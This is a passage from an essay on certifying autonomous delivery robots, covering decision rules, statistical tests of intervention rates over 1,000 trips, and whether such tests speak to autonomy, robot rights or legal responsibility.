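| Decision rules | Enter the lift only when it believes the lift is there; start a trip only when it believes its battery is above 30%; never choose a parking place that it believes blocks a fire exit | Model-check the agent, and test separately whether its beliefs are accurate |
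| Limit on interventions | Fewer than 0.3% of trips need any other human help | Count the interventions over a fixed number of trips |

The car industry calls the operating context the operational design domain, and Leahy and colleagues recommend extending the idea to other machines. For the decision rules, Luckcuck describes FRET, a tool that automatically translates requirements in structured English into temporal logic. The office manager can then read the same rules that the engineers check.

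*SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for checking information, explains that temporal logic can easily express a rule such as "the alarm sounds within ten steps". The limit on interventions is different because it requires counting how often they happen, which the simplest temporal logics cannot do. The office therefore needs statistics to check this limit.

Staff can still press the emergency stop, but doing so counts as an intervention. A trip also counts as needing help if the parcel is late, even if nobody helped. Otherwise, a robot that got stuck in a lift door and received no help would be recorded as having needed none.

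A random walker would almost certainly fail this test because most of its parcels would be late. If one did pass, the office would have no reason to complain, since the contract no longer describes the robot as autonomous.

### What 1,000 trips can show

Suppose the robot makes 1,000 test trips and needs no interventions. If the true probability of needing one is p on every trip, and the trips are independent, the probability of this result is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰. To find the highest rate that is still compatible with the result at 95% confidence, we set this probability to 5%:

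(1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/1000) ≈ 0.003.

The test therefore supports a rate below about 0.3% per trip. It does not show that the rate is zero.

| True share of trips that need an intervention | Probability of 1,000 trips without one |
|---|---|
| 1% | 0.004% |
| 0.3% | 5% |
| 0.1% | 37% |
| 0.01% | 90% |

The 95% describes the test, not the particular robot. It means that a robot that needs help on 0.3% or more of its trips has at most a 5% chance of passing.

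The office has to fix the number of trips in advance. If it keeps testing until the robot completes 1,000 trips in a row without help, even a poor robot will eventually pass. A plan that allows one intervention needs about 1,580 trips to support the same limit.

The trips may not be independent. Suppose the robot makes 100 trips on each of ten days, and whether it gets stuck depends mostly on how crowded the building is that day. The 1,000 trips are then closer to ten independent observations than to 1,000. Ten days without trouble support only the claim that fewer than about 26% of days have trouble.

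The result also applies only to the conditions tested. If all the trips took place in August while half the staff were on holiday, they show little about a busy week in November. A major software update would require a new test.

Rare accidents are much harder to measure. Leahy and colleagues give the example of a car that must have fewer than one accident per million hours of daytime driving on major highways. By the same calculation, testing this requirement would take about three million accident-free hours, or roughly 340 years of continuous driving by one car. Engineers therefore have to derive requirements for the sensors, control system and other parts, verify each requirement separately, and show that together they make the car safe enough.

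### Is this narrower property enough?

An obvious objection is that none of this verifies autonomy. An ordinary passenger lift could pass a similar test. It has a function, a building to work in, buttons that people may press, a rule against moving with its doors open, and a low rate of breakdowns. Passing would not show whether the lift chooses its own preferences or makes its own laws.

Defenders of the practical approach can reply that safety depends on the narrower property. If a robot runs over somebody's foot, the injury is the same whether or not the robot chose its own goals. The office can also use the result for planning, since with 200 trips a day and a rate below 0.3%, staff should expect to help the robot less than once a day on average.

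This reply is good for a robot whose decision rules stay fixed, but weaker for a machine that can rewrite its rules, because the machine's safety then depends partly on whether it can choose its own preferences.

The reply fails when the question is about rights. Someone might argue that erasing a robot's goals would wrong the robot, much as brainwashing wrongs a person. That argument depends on whether the robot's goals are its own in a morally important sense, and perhaps on whether the robot is conscious, not on how many parcels it has delivered without help.

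The requirements only partly help to assign responsibility. After an accident, they help investigators establish whether the robot broke a decision rule, whether somebody used it outside its operating context, and whether its sensors were faulty. Investigators can use this evidence to help divide the blame between the manufacturer, the office and its staff, but not to determine whether the robot itself could deserve any.

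Fisher and colleagues call an agent "innocent" if it caused danger only because its beliefs were inaccurate. A model checker can show that the agent's program never chooses an action that its beliefs list as dangerous. This helps find the fault, but calling a person innocent also assumes that they are capable of guilt. *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems* leaves the legal notion of responsibility to regulators and society. If a law excused manufacturers from harm that a machine caused "autonomously", a court would have to decide what the word means, and could not do so from the machine's record of successful deliveries.
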